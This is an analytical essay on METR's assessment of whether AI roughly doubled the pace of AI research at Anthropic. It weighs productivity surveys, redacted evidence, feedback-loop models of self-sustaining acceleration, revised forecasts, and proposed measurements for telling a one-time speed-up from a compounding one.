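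For now, AI mostly speeds up work that people direct. One researcher said that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, but that staff now try many more. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it could soon.

This fits the early test Salvaggio described, in which AI agents could handle the engineering in research but not the judgement it needs. A company can benefit greatly from such assistants while its people still choose what to investigate, but the full self-improvement argument requires AI that can make those choices too.

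Anthropic staff report much larger gains for themselves than METR found for the company. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them.

Even if they were accurate, they could be compatible with a much smaller gain in overall progress. Suppose that AI makes the work that takes up 44% of a research project's time 12 times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the whole project then goes about 1.7 times as fast. If AI made that work only six times as fast, the project would still go about 1.6 times as fast, so doubling the staff's productivity at those tasks barely changes the total. Even if AI did that work instantly,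 the project would go only about 1.8 times as fast. Further gains would require AI to speed up a wider range of work.

METR (2026) had already questioned such a survey in May, when its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report said that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. In a survey that METR (2026) published the same month, participants reported that AI tools made them three times as fast at the median, but that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Value may have risen less than speed because people took on tasks that were not worth doing before.

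Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of a fourfold productivity gain from AI. To meet it, a company would have to value its AI as much as having technical staff who worked without AI but did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Redwood considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had reached this level.

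Counts of code are more objective, but they measure only one kind of output. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times as much code would still imply that a researcher's total output had more than doubled. His colleagues disagree about the modelling, and he assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If Claude used twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase would be fourfold.

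### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts, which would help most in judging whether the speed-up will keep growing. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

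In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. His reasons may be sincere, but because of the redactions, the people best placed to challenge METR's reading of the data are mostly Anthropic employees.

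Bot Mutiny reports two further weaknesses in the process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. A METR team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR disclosed both weaknesses, and neither seems likely to have produced a false doubling.

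A more basic limitation is that the index covers tasks with results that are easy to grade, which are also the tasks on which reinforcement learning works best. Progress may have sped up less on the "messy" tasks that Chan and Huamani mention in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

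METR's figure may also be too low. Some of the growth rates METR examined had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness. Models are also close to the maximum score on many of the tests. A model that already gets 95% on a test can't gain more than five points, so the scores might not fully reflect a further acceleration.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its understanding changed several times as it learned more. The finding also concerns a company whose supply of chips is still growing, so it doesn't settle whether a shortage of compute would stop an explosion if the number of chips were fixed.

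### Two calculations from September

Two attempts to calculate the loop's strength appeared in September 2026, before METR's assessment. According to both, the loop was too weak to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers, the supply of compute and every other outside input stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that:

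*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

All three letters are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The first, *a*, is the effect of existing methods on the flow of new improvements, and it is below 1 when ideas get harder to find. The second, *b*, is the effect of AI capability on that flow, and the third, *c*, is the effect of better methods on AI capability. Multiplying *b* by *c* therefore gives the strength of the full loop from better methods to better AI and back to better methods.

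Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so progress slows down even though AI is helping. If AI became twice as useful to research, *b* would rise to 1.6 and the total to 1.2, and progress would accelerate without any new chips or staff.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. They find that each extra point would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15% to meet the condition. They estimate from the gains AI engineers report that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents came out. They call this a rough calculation and say the figure has been increasing.

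The next table shows how these percentages would affect the pace of progress if all other inputs stayed fixed and progress sped up in proportion to productivity gains.

| Productivity gain per point | Pace after 10 points | Pace after 20 points | Pace after 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 15% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

If each point makes researchers 9% more productive, ten points make them 2.4 times as productive. But the remaining improvements become so much harder to find that researchers would need to be four times as productive to keep up the old pace.

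Naam is more sceptical. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger. The two results aren't independent, because Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses Cunningham and colleagues' model. They probably differ because Cunningham and colleagues start from engineers' reports of their own productivity, whereas Naam also uses OpenAI's data on its progress and argues that impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns in real research.

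If Naam's comparison uses the same 15% threshold, each point would raise research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%. Ten points would then raise it by 16% to 34%, compared with 137% under the other estimate.

Naam wrote on 27 September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's data weakens that claim, because an approximate doubling at a leading company is at least a sign of acceleration. The data doesn't weaken his argument that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, because Anthropic's resources were growing throughout the period METR studied.

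This is also why the doubling doesn't refute Cunningham and colleagues. In the 9% case, ten points of progress raise productivity 2.4-fold, but a fourfold rise is needed to maintain the pace. Suppose extra staff and compute also increase research effort 3.4-fold. Progress then goes twice as fast as before. Without AI it would have slowed to about 0.85 of its former pace, so AI accounts for the whole acceleration. METR could therefore be right that AI caused most of the speed-up, even if the loop was still below the threshold for sustaining itself.

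The new data suggests that the 9% figure may be out of date, because it is an average over the period since coding agents arrived, while METR's evidence includes stronger models that Anthropic's researchers were using in the autumn. A rise from 9% to 15% would be much less surprising than a rise from 2% to 15%. But METR measured how fast the index rose, and nobody outside the company can calculate the gain per point from that rate without knowing how quickly the other inputs grew and how much harder the research became.

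Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training code more efficient, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop could become self-sustaining for narrow capabilities while broad ones improved much more slowly. An index of easily graded tasks is better at detecting acceleration in narrow capabilities than in broad ones.

### Revised expectations

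A doubling was more than many specialists had expected. METR explains that a large acceleration would be surprising because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so something else would have to increase greatly to compensate. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi. If METR's guess of 80% is right, its figures imply that AI sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7.

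Zvi also puts the doubling several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in which AI research accelerates rapidly. He says the assessment moved many people towards earlier dates, though he changed his own view only slightly because he had expected something like it. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's data on how much research its AI does. If that trend held, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of the year.

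Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If the pace doubled once and then stayed there, the extrapolation would give a much later date.

She also thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

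Whether it already has is less clear than Cotra suggests. METR compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate. But the policy also counts a doubling that the company only expects, and a 1.9-fold acceleration with signs of further increases comes very close to that.

Anthropic's earlier statements show that small differences can matter a lot near a threshold. In the public version of an August document, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version it put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private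 indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Skeptics have a reasonable case, because all the new forecasts extrapolate from roughly a year of data from one company, and the figure that prompted them could be as low as 1.3. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about runaway growth. He doubts that the dispute matters much in practice because he expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way.

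### Telling a one-time speed-up from a compounding one

A pace that has doubled after one year could lead to very different futures. In the table, a company's index rises by 10 points a year until something changes, and the columns show the total points gained since the change.

| Years after the change | One jump of 10 points, then the old pace | The pace doubles once | The pace doubles every year |
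|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 140 |

METR's data on the newest unreleased models makes a single jump look less likely than a lasting change in the trend. The data can't yet distinguish a lasting change from a compounding process. A second year of data would, but a compounding process would be far along by then, so more frequent measurements from inside companies would be much more useful.

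Temporary accelerations have precedents. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again once reinforcement learning accounted for a large share of compute spending. A developer that raises this share from 1% to 50% multiplies the compute for reinforcement learning by 50, but it can't repeat that increase. METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster counts against a simple version of this explanation at Anthropic, though other changes in training could have a similar one-time effect.

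Industry totals can also accelerate when no company does. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. For example, if one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while another starts with 10% and grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. A test for compounding therefore has to follow each company separately over time.

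Cunningham and colleagues would most like AI companies to publish how fast their internal algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI assistants, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The first two figures would show how much progress came from growing inputs. If progress per unit of input kept falling, the feedback loop would be too weak to sustain itself, even if scores rose quickly.

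If a company runs ten times as many AI agents and its research speeds up, the cause may be the number of agents rather than their greater ability, so any measure of the speedup should account for spending on agents. Anthropic gave METR its records of this spending, but the public has no way to compare the spending with the speedup.

In the earlier example, even an infinitely fast assistant brought only a 1.8-fold gain. The share of advances that AI makes on its own would help show whether that limit is moving. If AI took over half of the remaining human work, the limit would rise to about 3.6-fold. If AI only became faster at the tasks it already does, the speed-up would soon level off.

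The strength of the feedback loop also depends on how long each generation takes. Three unreleased models finished training within about four months, but their dates don't show whether each one helped to build the next. To find out, a company could record when staff begin using a new model, which improvements they make with it, and when those improvements first enter a training run. If the time from first use to that training run stopped shrinking, progress could still be fast, but the pace could not rise towards a singularity.

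Companies could measure the strength of the loop more directly with an experiment. For two months, they could give the newest internal model to a random half of their research teams and the previous model to the other half, with the same compute budget. They would compare how much each half improved training efficiency, and repeat the test with the next model. Teams share ideas, and two months is short for research, so the results would be noisy. But if each new model brought a smaller advantage than the last for the same gain on the index, a one-time speed-up would become the more likely explanation.
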